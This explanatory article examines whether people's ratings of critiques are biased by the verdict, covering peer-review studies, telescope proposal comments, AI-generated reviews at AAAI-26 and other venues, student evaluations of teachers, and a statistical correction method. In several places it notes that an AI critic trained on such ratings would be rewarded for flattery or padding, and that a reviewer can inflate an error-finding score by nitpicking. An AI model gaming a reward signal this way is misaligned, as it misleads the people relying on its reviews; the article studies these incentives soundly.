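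Even a fairly low error rate adds up over a whole review. If a review makes six criticisms and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is mistaken is 63% at Ryu and colleagues' rate for weaknesses and 26% at Song and colleagues' rate for comments on language-processing papers. Reject reviews probably contain more criticisms, and a reviewer who overlooks an experiment is likely to score the paper lower for lacking it. Well-informed authors would then rate reject reviews lower than outsiders do, even if they had no vanity.

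Some survey data are consistent with this. When Kühne and colleagues held the reviewer's score constant, authors still gave higher overall ratings to reviews they found helpful, and to reviewers who seemed to have made an effort to understand the paper, so the ratings did not depend on the score alone. But the same authors also judged helpfulness and effort, and someone annoyed by a review could have marked it down on every question.

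In Rastogi and colleagues' survey of NeurIPS 2021, authors said in about half of the responses that the reviews had changed their opinion of their paper. Even for rejected papers, authors reported a more positive opinion in over 30% of responses. Those reviews may have contained unexpected praise, or the authors may have been compensating for the rejection.

Three findings suggest that superior knowledge isn't the main cause of the gap. First, the non-authors at NeurIPS included people who had reviewed the same paper. They knew it much better than a casual reader and should have noticed at least some of the mistakes, yet their ratings did not vary strongly with the verdict.

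The gap in coverage ratings is also hard to explain by authors' knowledge of their papers. Coverage meant whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. Anyone holding the review can check this, and having written the paper helps very little. Authors still rated the coverage of reject reviews 0.97 points lower. The gap was 1.28 for substantiation, which meant whether the reviewer's factual arguments were correct, and where an author's knowledge should matter most. If general dislike of a review affects both ratings equally, knowledge accounts for at most about a quarter of the larger gap. This estimate is rough, because an author who finds a serious error in a review may lower its coverage rating too.

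Kühne and colleagues asked authors whether each score they had received was too low, adequate or too high. Depending on the kind of score, authors called 66–77% adequate and almost all the rest too low. They called only 4 of the 175 overall scores too high. Reviewers who misread papers should sometimes do so in the author's favour, for instance by crediting a method with more than it does. Authors who knew better would notice those mistakes too. But they almost never called a score too high, which points to overconfidence or self-protection.

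It would not be very hard to collect data that settle the question. Experts could check every factual statement in a sample of matched pairs against the paper, then see whether the gap persists where neither review contains a mistake. If knowledge explains the gap, authors should mark down false praise as readily as false criticism. Even when reviews are free of errors, though, authors and reviewers could disagree about matters of judgement.

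Ryu and colleagues' students spent 244 hours checking 657 questions and criticisms, or about 22 minutes each. At that rate, checking 100 pairs of reviews with six points per review would take about 450 hours. AI systems are quicker but not yet reliable enough to do the job alone. When Song and colleagues had them score comments one at a time, the best system in each field scored the comment with an error worse than the one without only 64–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

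The need to keep whatever authors do know complicates attempts to remove their bias. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) cites the NeurIPS result to support a proposal that authors rate each review before they see its criticisms and score. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) objects that such ratings would be noisy, and that reviewers could raise them by writing vague summaries or inflating the list of strengths. The ratings would also miss poor negative reviews, which are probably what most authors want to complain about.

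### Outsiders make mistakes too

The comparison uses outsiders' ratings as its reference standard, but the same study found serious faults in those ratings. The clearest evidence is that padded versions of ten reviews scored about half a point higher than the originals. Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned each of 458 external reviewers to read the original or padded version of one review, without telling them that the experiment was about length.

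To pad a review, the researchers repeated its summary, copied in the paper's abstract and announced each part before it began. One padded review introduces a criticism with "The third and final con that I will point out". This padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding information about the paper's merits. A reader of the padded version had a 64% chance of giving a higher rating than a reader of the original, counting ties as half.

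Padding raised the rating for coverage most, by 0.83 points on the five-point scale. Constructiveness rose by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. Experience may weaken the effect a little, since the overall rating rose by 0.39 points among people who had served as meta-reviewers elsewhere at the conference and by 0.58 among the rest. But there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference may be due to chance.

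Length could account for only a small part of the authors' 1.41-point preference for accept reviews, even if every accept review had been the longer one in its pair. Padding almost tripled the length of a review and raised its rating by 0.56 points, whereas the reviews in a matched pair differed in length by a factor of 1.5 at most.

The experiment excluded authors because they had already seen the original reviews, so it's unclear whether padding impresses them as much as it impresses outsiders. Authors in Kühne and colleagues' survey did prefer longer reviews (a correlation of 0.50, or 0.43 with the score held constant), though some of those reviews may have been longer because they contained more substance.

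Outsiders also disagree with one another. The disagreement rate of 28–32% excludes ties, which made up 29% of comparisons of overall quality. With ties included, two people who rated the same two reviews clearly preferred the same one only about half the time. These figures cover all four kinds of evaluator, so some of the disagreement may be between an author and an outsider. Goldberg and colleagues mention that even co-authors, who know their work well, disagreed 32% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 about which of their joint papers made the greater contribution.

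On the model's estimates, averaging ten outside ratings instead of two would cut the share of this kind of noise from about a half to about a sixth. Averaging wouldn't correct for padding, because outsiders tend to err in the same direction by rating padded reviews too highly. Training an AI reviewer on outsiders' ratings instead of authors' ratings would therefore remove much of the incentive to flatter, but would keep an incentive to write too much.

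Both problems can already affect studies of AI reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues point to an experiment in which authors found GPT-4's reviews more helpful than some human reviews. They advise checking whether the AI's reviews were simply more positive, or longer, before concluding that they were better.

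## Hiding the verdict: telescope proposals and AI reviews at AAAI-26

One way to separate authors' dislike of a score from their dislike of the comments is to have them rate critiques that come without a score. ALMA, an observatory in Chile, hid the verdicts when it asked astronomers to rate comments on proposals for telescope time. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave authors AI reviews without verdicts. Neither set out to measure ego threat, and both changed several other things at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the verdict's effect.

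### Applicants for telescope time

Astronomers request more than seven times as much observing time as is available on the ALMA telescope. Since 2021 the applicants have reviewed most of the proposals themselves. Each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) and writes a comment on each. An applicant receives ten anonymous comments, each with the rank that reviewer gave the proposal.

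The ranks depend heavily on who gives them. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, looked at pairs of proposals that the same two reviewers had ranked. The reviewers agreed about which proposal was better only 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More than a quarter of proposals received both a 1 and a 10. Many applicants thus had both a kind and a harsh verdict on the same work, like the authors in the matched pairs at NeurIPS.

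In Cycles 8 to 10, the first three annual rounds of this system, ALMA asked applicants how helpful each comment was and showed them the rank that came with it. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) covers the first of these surveys, in which 442 applicants rated about 6,600 comments. ALMA asked them how much each comment would help to improve the proposal in future, and told them they could mark praise such as "best proposal I ever read" as unhelpful, since it gives them nothing to improve.

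Applicants who followed that instruction should have given poor marks to many of the comments that came with top ranks. Instead, applicants rated these comments more helpful than those that came with poor ranks. Donovan Meyer and colleagues call the correlation clear and strong, but they present it in a chart without a coefficient, so we can't compare its size with that of the correlations from earlier surveys of authors.

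Comment length can't explain the correlation. Applicants generally found longer comments more helpful, and reviewers wrote their longest comments about the proposals they ranked lowest, yet those comments still got worse ratings.

Some of the correlation, however, may reflect real differences in the quality of the comments. In about 12% of cases, reviewers said they knew little or nothing about the proposal's field. These reviewers tended to give worse ranks, and applicants were more likely to call their comments inaccurate than helpful. A reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal may rank it low and comment on it badly for the same reason. Such cases are probably too few to produce a strong correlation by themselves, but they would produce some even if every applicant rated the comments fairly.

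Applicants with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer, but an earlier survey suggests that this had little effect on the overall level of the ratings. When ALMA tried out the system in 2019, 70% of applicants answered the same question, and they rated 75% of the comments very or somewhat helpful (Carpenter, Donovan Meyer and colleagues, 2020, *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 7 Supplemental Call*). In Cycle 8, only 46% of applicants took part in the survey, but they rated a similar share of the comments, 73%, as very or somewhat helpful.

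### Raters who couldn't see the rank

Carpenter and Corvillón think that showing applicants the rank probably contributed to the bias. In a June 2026 summary, ALMA calls the link between ratings and outcomes a known limitation of the applicant surveys. For Cycle 12, in 2025, it therefore asked reviewers to rate randomly chosen comments by other reviewers on proposals they had reviewed themselves. They saw only the text, not the rank or any information about the writer. 228 reviewers made 3,420 ratings.

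| Applicants, rank visible (Cycles 8–10) | Share | Other reviewers, rank hidden (Cycle 12) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful | 22% | High quality | 54% |
| Somewhat helpful | 49% | Adequate | 36% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful | 27% | Low quality | 10% |
| Unprofessional | 2% | | |

The share of bad ratings was 29% when the rank was visible and 10% when it was hidden. The people and the scale also changed, so any of the three differences could have lowered the figure.

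The change of scale alone could explain much of the difference between the surveys. In Cycle 12, ALMA defined an adequate comment as one that offers some useful insights but lacks the detail, clarity or specificity to be fully effective. Some applicants would surely have called such a comment unhelpful. If they had done so for a third of the adequate comments, the share of bad ratings would rise from 10% to 22%, and nearly two thirds of the difference would disappear.

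The Cycle 12 raters also had less reason to be upset, because the comments weren't about their own proposals. Only 21% of eligible reviewers took part, and they were unusually diligent. For example, 92% had completed an optional second stage of reviewing, compared with 55% of the others. It's unclear whether diligent people judge other people's comments more strictly or more generously.

Two changes were made together where they could have been made separately, as the following table shows.

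| | Rank visible | Rank hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Cycles 8–10 | Not tried |
| Other reviewers | Not tried | Cycle 12 |

ALMA could have measured how much the rank itself annoys applicants by also hiding it from some of them. It could also have shown the ranks to some of the other reviewers, to check whether a poor rank makes a comment look worse to someone with nothing at stake. Applicants and reviewers would need to use the same scale.

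Carpenter and Corvillón break the Cycle 12 ratings down by the commenter's career stage and expertise, but not by rank. ALMA could still do this, because it has the rank that went with each comment, even though the raters didn't know it. If the blind ratings also fall as the rank gets worse, then comments with poor ranks really are worse, or at least look worse to outsiders.

The blind raters thought that reviewers who knew little about a field wrote comments about as good as those of specialists, but the applicants in Cycle 8 had often called the non-specialists' comments inaccurate. Perhaps the applicants noticed mistakes that other astronomers missed, which would support the view that authors know their own work best. Or they may have been annoyed by the worse ranks that non-specialists tended to give. Comparing applicants' ratings of specialists and non-specialists who gave the same rank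 would help distinguish these explanations.

Even in a perfect comparison, hiding the number would not hide the verdict completely, because someone who reads that a proposal's science case is weak can guess that it ranked poorly. Hiding the number can therefore show how much the number adds, but not how people would respond to criticism if they had no idea what the critic had concluded.

### Rating a review before its criticisms

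*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* proposes holding back the criticism as well as the score, in two stages. Authors would first receive only the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's clarifying questions. They would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions showed careful reading. The conference would then release the weaknesses and the scores, and authors could not change their ratings afterwards. The people who make the final decisions would see these ratings, along with the reviewer's average rating across several papers.

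Under the proposal, a length limit would discourage reviewers from padding the list of strengths, and a conference could exempt reviewers of very weak submissions, who may struggle to find strengths to list. The paper also argues that a reviewer can't describe a submission's strengths properly without understanding it, so a generic list of compliments should get a low rating.

However, *Want Better ML Reviews?* points out that much of a review's quality depends on whether its criticisms are sound and well supported. The authors would be rating everything in the review except those criticisms. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings to train an AI critic, because the critic would be rewarded for well-informed praise but not for finding real flaws.

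Staged release could still help measure bias. NeurIPS authors gave reviewers who recommended acceptance much higher marks for understanding the paper. If authors rated understanding before seeing the criticisms and scores, any such gap in those ratings couldn't be a reaction to them. A researcher could then ask the same question after the release, using the second rating only for research. Some authors would have good reasons to lower their rating, because a criticism can expose a misunderstanding that wasn't apparent from the summary. But a large drop would be hard to justify if all the criticisms were correct.

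### AI reviews without a score

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage at AAAI-26. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. Authors could read the AI reviews, which detailed their papers' strengths and weaknesses but gave no scores or recommendations. The AI reviews didn't replace any human reviewers, although the senior committee members who recommended decisions could read them.

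The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. The process cost less than a dollar per paper.

The conference attached a voluntary questionnaire to every review, human or AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. The 5,834 responses came from authors, reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine statements that allowed a comparison. The table gives the main differences between the average ratings, with a minus sign where the AI reviews did worse.

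| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors accurately | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Made useful suggestions about presentation | +0.54 |
| Made useful suggestions about research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoided overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Avoided technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
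| Avoided wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

These averages are flawed because authors and committee members rated different mixtures of reviews. Authors supplied 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews, and Biswas and colleagues pooled all the responses in each category. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, and nobody preferred the AI reviews, pooling would still give the AI reviews a lead of 0.18 points. That lead is too small to explain the largest differences in the table, but it is bigger than the smallest one.

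Biswas and colleagues also compared AI and human reviews within each group, which avoids this problem. The differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

### Does the missing score explain the preference?

The differences are larger among authors, as we would expect if authors resented being scored. Only the human reviewers gave them scores. Committee members read the same reviews, but their own work was not at stake. The comparison resembles an author penalty, with scored human reviews in place of harsh critiques and unscored AI reviews in place of mild ones.

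However, the AI reviews differed from the human ones in much more than the missing score. Criticism from a machine may threaten an author's public image less, because no colleague has formed a low opinion of the work. Committee members had a different stake, since they were judging a system that does part of their job. If they were reluctant to praise it, the gap between the groups would reflect their reluctance as much as the authors' resentment.

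Respondents often complained that the AI reviews were too long. The length could still have raised the reviews' ratings, especially for thoroughness, as padding did at NeurIPS. But length would explain the difference between authors' and committee members' ratings only if it impressed authors more.

The timing of the survey also differed between authors. If the conference rejected a paper after the first phase, its authors received the survey with the rejection. The other authors received it at the start of the period for replying to reviews, before they knew the final decision. The first group could blame the human reviewers for the rejection, whereas the AI had made no recommendation.

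Self-selection may be the most serious difficulty. Authors answered 2,500 questionnaires about human reviews and 575 about AI reviews, more than four times as many. Committee members answered 1,325 about human reviews and 1,434 about AI reviews. Papers had more human reviews than AI reviews for both groups, so authors and committee members must have differed in which reviews they chose to rate. If authors were especially likely to respond when a human review had angered them, their average rating of human reviews would be too low and their preference for AI reviews would look too strong.

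The answers do suggest that respondents were judging the reviews' content. AAAI respondents thought the AI made more technical errors and nitpicked more than human reviewers, and in written comments they described it as weak at judging a paper's novelty and significance. A general dislike of scored reviews should instead have made the AI look better on every question, just as NeurIPS authors rated reviews recommending acceptance higher on all four criteria.

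In another question, authors compared the two kinds of review directly: 34.4% agreed that the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, and 37.6% disagreed. This result is much less favourable to the AI reviews than the separate ratings are. The AI may have been more thorough without finding much of importance, or something other than content may have lowered the separate ratings of human reviews.

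Biswas and colleagues also split authors' ratings of thoroughness by whether the conference eventually accepted the paper. Both accepted and rejected authors found the AI reviews more thorough, so anger over a rejection can't be the only reason. The preference could still be stronger among rejected authors, which would point to an effect of the outcome. But some authors in both groups answered before they knew the decision, which would make any such effect harder to detect.

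In both groups, ratings of human reviews varied more widely than ratings of AI reviews. Scores may have caused this by pushing some ratings up and others down. We would also expect this if thousands of human reviewers differ in diligence while a single AI system works in much the same way every time. To separate these explanations, a conference could show authors the human reviewers' scores before they rate their reviews for a random half of papers, and afterwards for the rest.

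### Errors planted in AAAI papers

Ratings alone can't show whether the AI was good at finding technical errors, so Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark whose results don't depend on how authors or reviewers feel. They took 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference and used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to produce 783 altered versions, each with one error inserted into the text. An AI judge then checked whether the system's review identified the error and quoted a relevant passage to support the finding.

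| Type of error | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% when the team asked a model for a review with a single prompt. Authors' pride could not have influenced this improvement. Two people checked 40 of the AI judge's decisions and agreed that 39 were correct.

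The planted errors were less reliable. Two people independently examined 35 of them, and both judged 22 to be faults that a reviewer should point out and nine to be too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other four. Errors of presentation and significance were the weakest, with only three of the seven in each category accepted by both people. A system can therefore raise its score by complaining about trivial matters, a fault that survey respondents found in the AI reviews. Like Litvak's count of planted errors, this score doesn't fall when a reviewer makes false accusations.

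The benchmark also had no human participants, so it can't confirm that the AI finds more errors than human reviewers do. The only evidence for that comparison is the survey ratings, where the AI led by 0.67 points. Giving the same altered papers to human reviewers would show how much of that lead reflects a real difference in ability.

### When the AI is the harsher critic

At AAAI-26, the human reviewers gave the verdicts. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) covers two smaller computer science venues where the AI was sometimes harsher than the humans. Each paper received at least two human reviews and a clearly labelled ChatGPT review, which the organisers ignored when deciding what to accept. After the decisions, about a third of the invited authors (56 people, from 40 papers) answered a questionnaire.

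Most of them (84%) called the AI review useful, and 80% said it had identified issues the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. But 53% of those at LifeCLEF 2025, a venue for machine learning competitions, trusted the AI review less than the human reviews, as did 62% at CVWW 2026, a computer vision workshop. Nearly half of the authors at each venue also considered it less useful than the human reviews.

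Human reviewers gave one CVWW author two accepts and a weak accept, while ChatGPT's assessment averaged a weak reject. The author complained that ChatGPT had "hugely amplified" limitations that the paper openly acknowledged. The complaint could be a defensive reaction to the harshest verdict or a fair description of a badly calibrated review. The organisers had instructed ChatGPT to be demanding, and several authors thought it was applying the standards of a top conference to a regional workshop. At LifeCLEF, the first test reviews were too positive, so the organisers added the instruction "Act more like a Reviewer 2", which is academic slang for a hostile reviewer. Some LifeCLEF authors found the resulting reviews too strict.

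The AAAI authors favoured the AI reviews on most questions, while the authors in Leblanc and Picek's study trusted human reviewers more. Whether their papers were accepted could explain both results. At least four fifths of Leblanc and Picek's group must have had a paper accepted, since they reported changing its final version in response to the AI review. They had reason to be pleased with their human reviewers, while many AAAI authors had just been rejected by theirs. But the AAAI reviews also came from a much more elaborate system, and we can't tell from 56 people at two small venues which difference mattered.

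Harshness alone doesn't seem to have made authors dismiss the AI reviews. ChatGPT's instructions were more demanding from the outset at CVWW, yet 96% of authors there found its review useful, compared with 73% at LifeCLEF. CVWW used a newer model, GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, and its authors were more senior, so better reviews or more experienced readers may explain the higher figure.

Authors also used more of the AI's advice than their trust in it would suggest. Across the two venues, 82% said they had included at least some of its feedback in the final version of their paper. Researchers would have missed most of this benefit by asking only about trust, but counting changes also leaves out the advice that authors rejected for good reasons.

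## Student ratings of teachers, later grades, and a method of correction

At many universities, teachers grade their students and the students then rate the teachers. A grade is a judgement of the student's work, so a poor grade may lower the rating much as a low score lowers an author's rating of a review. However, the student rates the whole course, and the grade is only part of it. Unlike conferences, universities also have a later result for nearly every student. If a calculus teacher taught well, the students should do better in the engineering courses that build on calculus, whether or not they enjoyed the lectures.

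This comparison is usually misleading because students choose their teachers. If the strongest students sign up with the most popular teacher, that teacher's classes will do well afterwards even if the lectures were poor. Researchers have therefore studied institutions that assign students to teachers at random.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The Academy randomly assigns students to sections of about 20 in each compulsory course, and all sections of a course share a syllabus and an exam. The calculus professors divide the exam questions among themselves, and each marks their share for every student, so a professor can't win over a class by marking it leniently.

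Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on the class's scores in calculus and, separately, in later compulsory courses that require calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation. But the professors who raised calculus scores the most weren't the ones who raised later scores the most.

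Students rated the first group higher. The table shows how much a professor's estimated effects changed with each extra point in average rating. The changes are in standard deviations across professors.

| Question on the form | Effect on calculus scores | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
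| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

Students thus reported learning more from professors whose classes later did worse. As with the NeurIPS reviews, asking about specific qualities did not help, since all six answers showed the same pattern. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

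Professors differed so little in their effects that an extra point in ratings went with a drop of at most about 0.03 standard deviations in a student's later scores. The conflict between the two effects is also less certain than the rankings suggest. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by each effect, the ranks correlated at −0.68, but the variances and covariance in their model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. In a 2008 version of the paper that covered more subjects, they described ratings only as poor predictors of later achievement. It is safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the teachers who helped students most in the long run than that highly rated teachers generally helped them less.

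### A similar result at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, found a similar result at an ordinary university, where students may be more typical than officer cadets. They followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned students to classes separately for each compulsory course, such as mathematics or accounting. All classes in a degree programme took the same exam, though teachers usually marked their own students' papers.

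Braga and colleagues measured the effectiveness of each of 230 classes by its students' grades in other compulsory courses taken in the same term or later. They adjusted for the students' ability and background, class size, lecture times and the teacher's age, rank and research record. On average, the gap between the most and least effective classes in a course was 23% of a standard deviation in grades, or nearly 0.8 points on Italy's 30-point scale. The figure depends on the method of calculation, and Braga and colleagues put it at 43% in another draft.

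Teachers whose effectiveness was one standard deviation higher were rated about half a standard deviation lower on overall teaching quality. That would move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. But ratings were 24% of a standard deviation higher when the teacher's effect on grades in their own course was one standard deviation higher.

### Explanations other than ego threat

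The Bocconi students filled in the forms before the exam, so resentment over their exam grades can't explain these results. They may still have expected to do badly, and a demanding course can make a struggling student feel stupid long before any grade arrives.

The Air Force data don't settle the question either, because Carrell and West compared professors' average ratings over their careers, which can't show whether the students with the worst grades gave the worst ratings. Because the professors marked jointly, students had little reason to accuse their own professor of unfair marking, but they could still blame the teaching for a poor grade.

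Braga and colleagues suggest that students dislike the effort that good teaching demands of them. In their model, a teacher spends a share μ of the course on real teaching and the rest on coaching for the exam. Coaching alone earns every student the same grade, c, without any work. Real teaching earns a grade h(e) that rises with the student's effort e:

grade = μh(e) + (1 − μ)c

satisfaction = grade − e²/(2a)

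The last term is the burden of effort, which is smaller for students with more ability, a. Students choose the amount of effort that maximizes their satisfaction. A slight increase in real teaching then changes their satisfaction in proportion to h(e) − c. Able students work hard enough to earn more than the coached grade, so they prefer the demanding teacher, while weaker students prefer the coach. If students rate courses by their satisfaction, a good teacher of a weak class will get poor ratings.

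Some of the data fit this model. In classes with the largest shares of high-scoring students, the negative link between effectiveness and ratings was only about a quarter as strong as in the whole sample. However, ego threat predicts the same pattern, because a demanding course is more threatening to students who can't keep up. Braga and colleagues also found that students gave lower ratings on cold or rainy days. Students answered before that day's lecture and were judging the whole term, so the weather probably affected their mood and not the teaching. This supports the idea that ratings reflect how students feel, but doesn't show whether hard work or wounded pride caused those feelings.

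Teaching to the test could produce the same results without any resentment. Air Force professors saw the exam in advance and could concentrate on what it covered. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than students of newer professors but better in later courses, perhaps because the experienced professors taught more than the exam required. In this explanation, a high rating would be an honest mistake, because a student who has just done well in calculus has good reason to think the teaching worked and can't know what aeronautics will require.

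The later grades might also be misleading. Carrell and West mention that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to repair their record. A bad teacher would then appear to have improved later results, and the low ratings would have been fair. At Bocconi, Braga and colleagues recalculated teachers' effectiveness after adjusting for students' grades in all earlier courses, and the estimates hardly changed. This makes the catch-up explanation less likely there, although grades are an imperfect measure of how hard students work.

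A university could isolate the effect of the grade by telling a random half of each class their grades before they rate the teacher, and the other half afterwards. The first-year courses in Boring, Ottoboni and Stark's *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* would suit such an experiment because students couldn't choose their section instructors, who gave them interim grades.

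### Easy teachers at the Naval Academy

*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) disputes that teaching to the test is the problem. Insler and colleagues studied the US Naval Academy, which assigns first-year students to teachers more or less at random. In calculus, chemistry and physics, a committee marks a common final exam, but each teacher decides part of the course grade. The researchers could therefore distinguish teachers whose students did well on the common exam from teachers who gave generous grades.

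Teachers who were one standard deviation better at raising exam scores also raised grades in the next course by about 0.03 points on a four-point scale. This benefit should have disappeared if they had only coached students for the exam. Teachers who were one standard deviation more generous with course grades lowered grades in the next course by about 0.06 points. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades mislead students about how hard they need to work. This fits their finding that generous grading lowered later grades more outside science and mathematics, where the next course may build on little of the earlier material. For example, half the students take history before political science, and the rest take political science first.

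The researchers also collected ratings from RateMyProfessors, a public website where students rate a teacher's overall quality and difficulty separately. Students of highly rated teachers did slightly worse in the next course, as in the two earlier studies. But students tend to give difficult teachers low ratings. Among equally difficult teachers, students of the higher-rated ones did better later, and the positive effect of difficulty was about four times as large as that of ratings.

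| Teacher's reputation | Students' grade in the next course |
|---|---|
| Difficult, low overall rating | +0.05 |
| Easy, high overall rating | −0.12 |
| Easy, low overall rating | −0.16 |

These figures are in grade points, relative to teachers who were not in the top or bottom quarter on both scales. The last row suggests that students recognise some bad teaching even when the teacher demands little of them. Their ratings contain useful information, but their dislike of demanding teachers obscures it.

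This dislike may not come from ego threat. A student may call a teacher difficult because of the weekly problem sets or because of a humiliating C, and the website doesn't record which. Holding difficulty constant removes some of both effects. The ratings are also a poor sample, since students volunteered them and only 321 of 686 teachers had any. Still, Insler and colleagues' result suggests that ratings become more useful after adjusting for something unpleasant that came with the teaching.

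### A correction based on the order of grades

Grades are an obvious thing to adjust for because the university already has them. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing so, designed for authors' ratings of reviews as well as students' ratings of teachers.

The method assumes only that the bias rises with the grade. Nobody using it needs to know why students with bad grades give lower ratings, or how much lower. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by the statistician Valen Johnson that teachers can often double their odds of a high rating by giving As instead of Bs or Cs.

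They treat the rating that student j gives to teacher i as a sum of three parts:

y(i, j) = x(i) + b(i, j) + z(i, j)

Here x is the teacher's true quality, b is the bias caused by the grade, and z is random noise. The method looks for values of x and b that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (y(i, j) − x(i) − b(i, j))² + λ Σ b(i, j)²

The method allows only biases that follow the order of the grades. If one student got a higher grade than another, the first student's bias must be at least as large as the second's, even if they had different teachers. The method depends on these comparisons between classes. Suppose a student with a B rated one teacher 9, and a student with a C rated another teacher 12. The first student's bias must be at least as large as the second's, so the three-point gap can't be due to the grades and must come from noise or a difference in teaching quality.

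The first sum measures how much of the ratings remains unexplained, which the method counts as noise. The second sum penalises large biases, and the weight λ (lambda) controls how heavily.

With a weight of zero, there is no penalty for bias, and the method explains as much as it can by bias. Often several solutions fit equally well, and the method then uses the one with the smallest sum of squared biases. A zero weight suits data in which grades strongly affect ratings and there is little noise. As the weight grows towards infinity, the estimated biases shrink to zero, and each teacher's estimated quality becomes the average rating. A very large weight is best when grades have no effect and the ratings contain only noise.

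Wang and colleagues also assume that the biases average zero across all students. The method therefore adjusts teachers' ratings relative to one another but leaves the overall average unchanged. If every student in the university rated every teacher a point too low, the method would not correct the error.

### Two equally good teachers

Suppose teachers A and B both have a true quality of 10 and four students each. The table ranks the eight students by grade, from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest). Each student's bias is the rank minus 4.5, and there is no noise.

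| Grade rank | Teacher | Bias | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | A | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | A | −1.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | B | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | A | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | B | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | B | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | B | 3.5 | 13.5 |

A's average rating is 8.25 and B's is 11.75, so B appears to be 3.5 points better. The entire difference is due to B's students getting higher grades.

With a weight of zero, the method can explain every rating perfectly by setting each bias to the rating minus the teacher's quality. It then has to check that these biases follow the order of the grades. Students who are next to each other in the ranking and have the same teacher cause no difficulty, because their ratings already rise with their ranks. That leaves three pairs of neighbours with different teachers:

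- Ranks 3 and 4 require 8.5 − x(A) ≤ 9.5 − x(B), so B can be at most one point better than A.
- Ranks 4 and 5 require 9.5 − x(B) ≤ 10.5 − x(A), so A can be at most one point better than B.
- Ranks 5 and 6 require 10.5 − x(A) ≤ 11.5 − x(B), which again limits B's lead to one point.

Any two qualities within a point of each other therefore fit the ratings perfectly, including the true values of 10 and 10. The method has to break the tie by choosing the smallest biases, which pulls each estimate as close to the raw average as the limits allow. It estimates 9.5 for A and 10.5 for B, and the squared biases add up to 30, compared with 42 for the true qualities.

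The correction removes 2.5 of the 3.5 points by which B appeared better. It can't remove the last point, because the order of the grades is compatible with a real difference of that size. A heavier penalty makes the correction smaller, so with a weight of 1, the estimates are 8.67 and 11.33, and B keeps a lead of 2.67 points.

### Pass or fail

Now suppose the university records only whether students passed. Both teachers have a true quality of 4. Students who fail rate their teacher one point too low, and students who pass rate their teacher one point too high. Three of A's four students fail, so A's ratings are 3, 3, 3 and 5, with an average of 3.5. Only one of B's students fails, so B's ratings are 3, 5, 5 and 5, with an average of 4.5.

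The method leaves these averages unchanged. If 3.5 and 4.5 are taken as the true qualities, the students who failed have biases of −0.5 (A's students) and −1.5 (B's), and those who passed have biases of 1.5 (A's) and 0.5 (B's). Everyone who passed has a higher bias than everyone who failed, so the raw averages already satisfy the ordering.

No choice of weight would help. With a weight of zero, any difference in quality of up to two points in either direction fits the data, and the tie-break gives the raw averages. A positive weight only shrinks all the biases by the same proportion, which doesn't change their order. More students wouldn't help either if they all gave ratings of 3 or 5, because the limit would still be two points and the averages of such ratings can't differ by more than that.

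A simpler method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison gets the right answer here. It averages the ratings within each grade, then gives each grade the same weight for every teacher. Both teachers average 3 from students who failed and 5 from students who passed, so both get 4. The method works because it assumes that students with the same grade have the same average bias whoever taught them. This is a stronger assumption than the ordering alone, which allows A's failing students to be less biased than B's.

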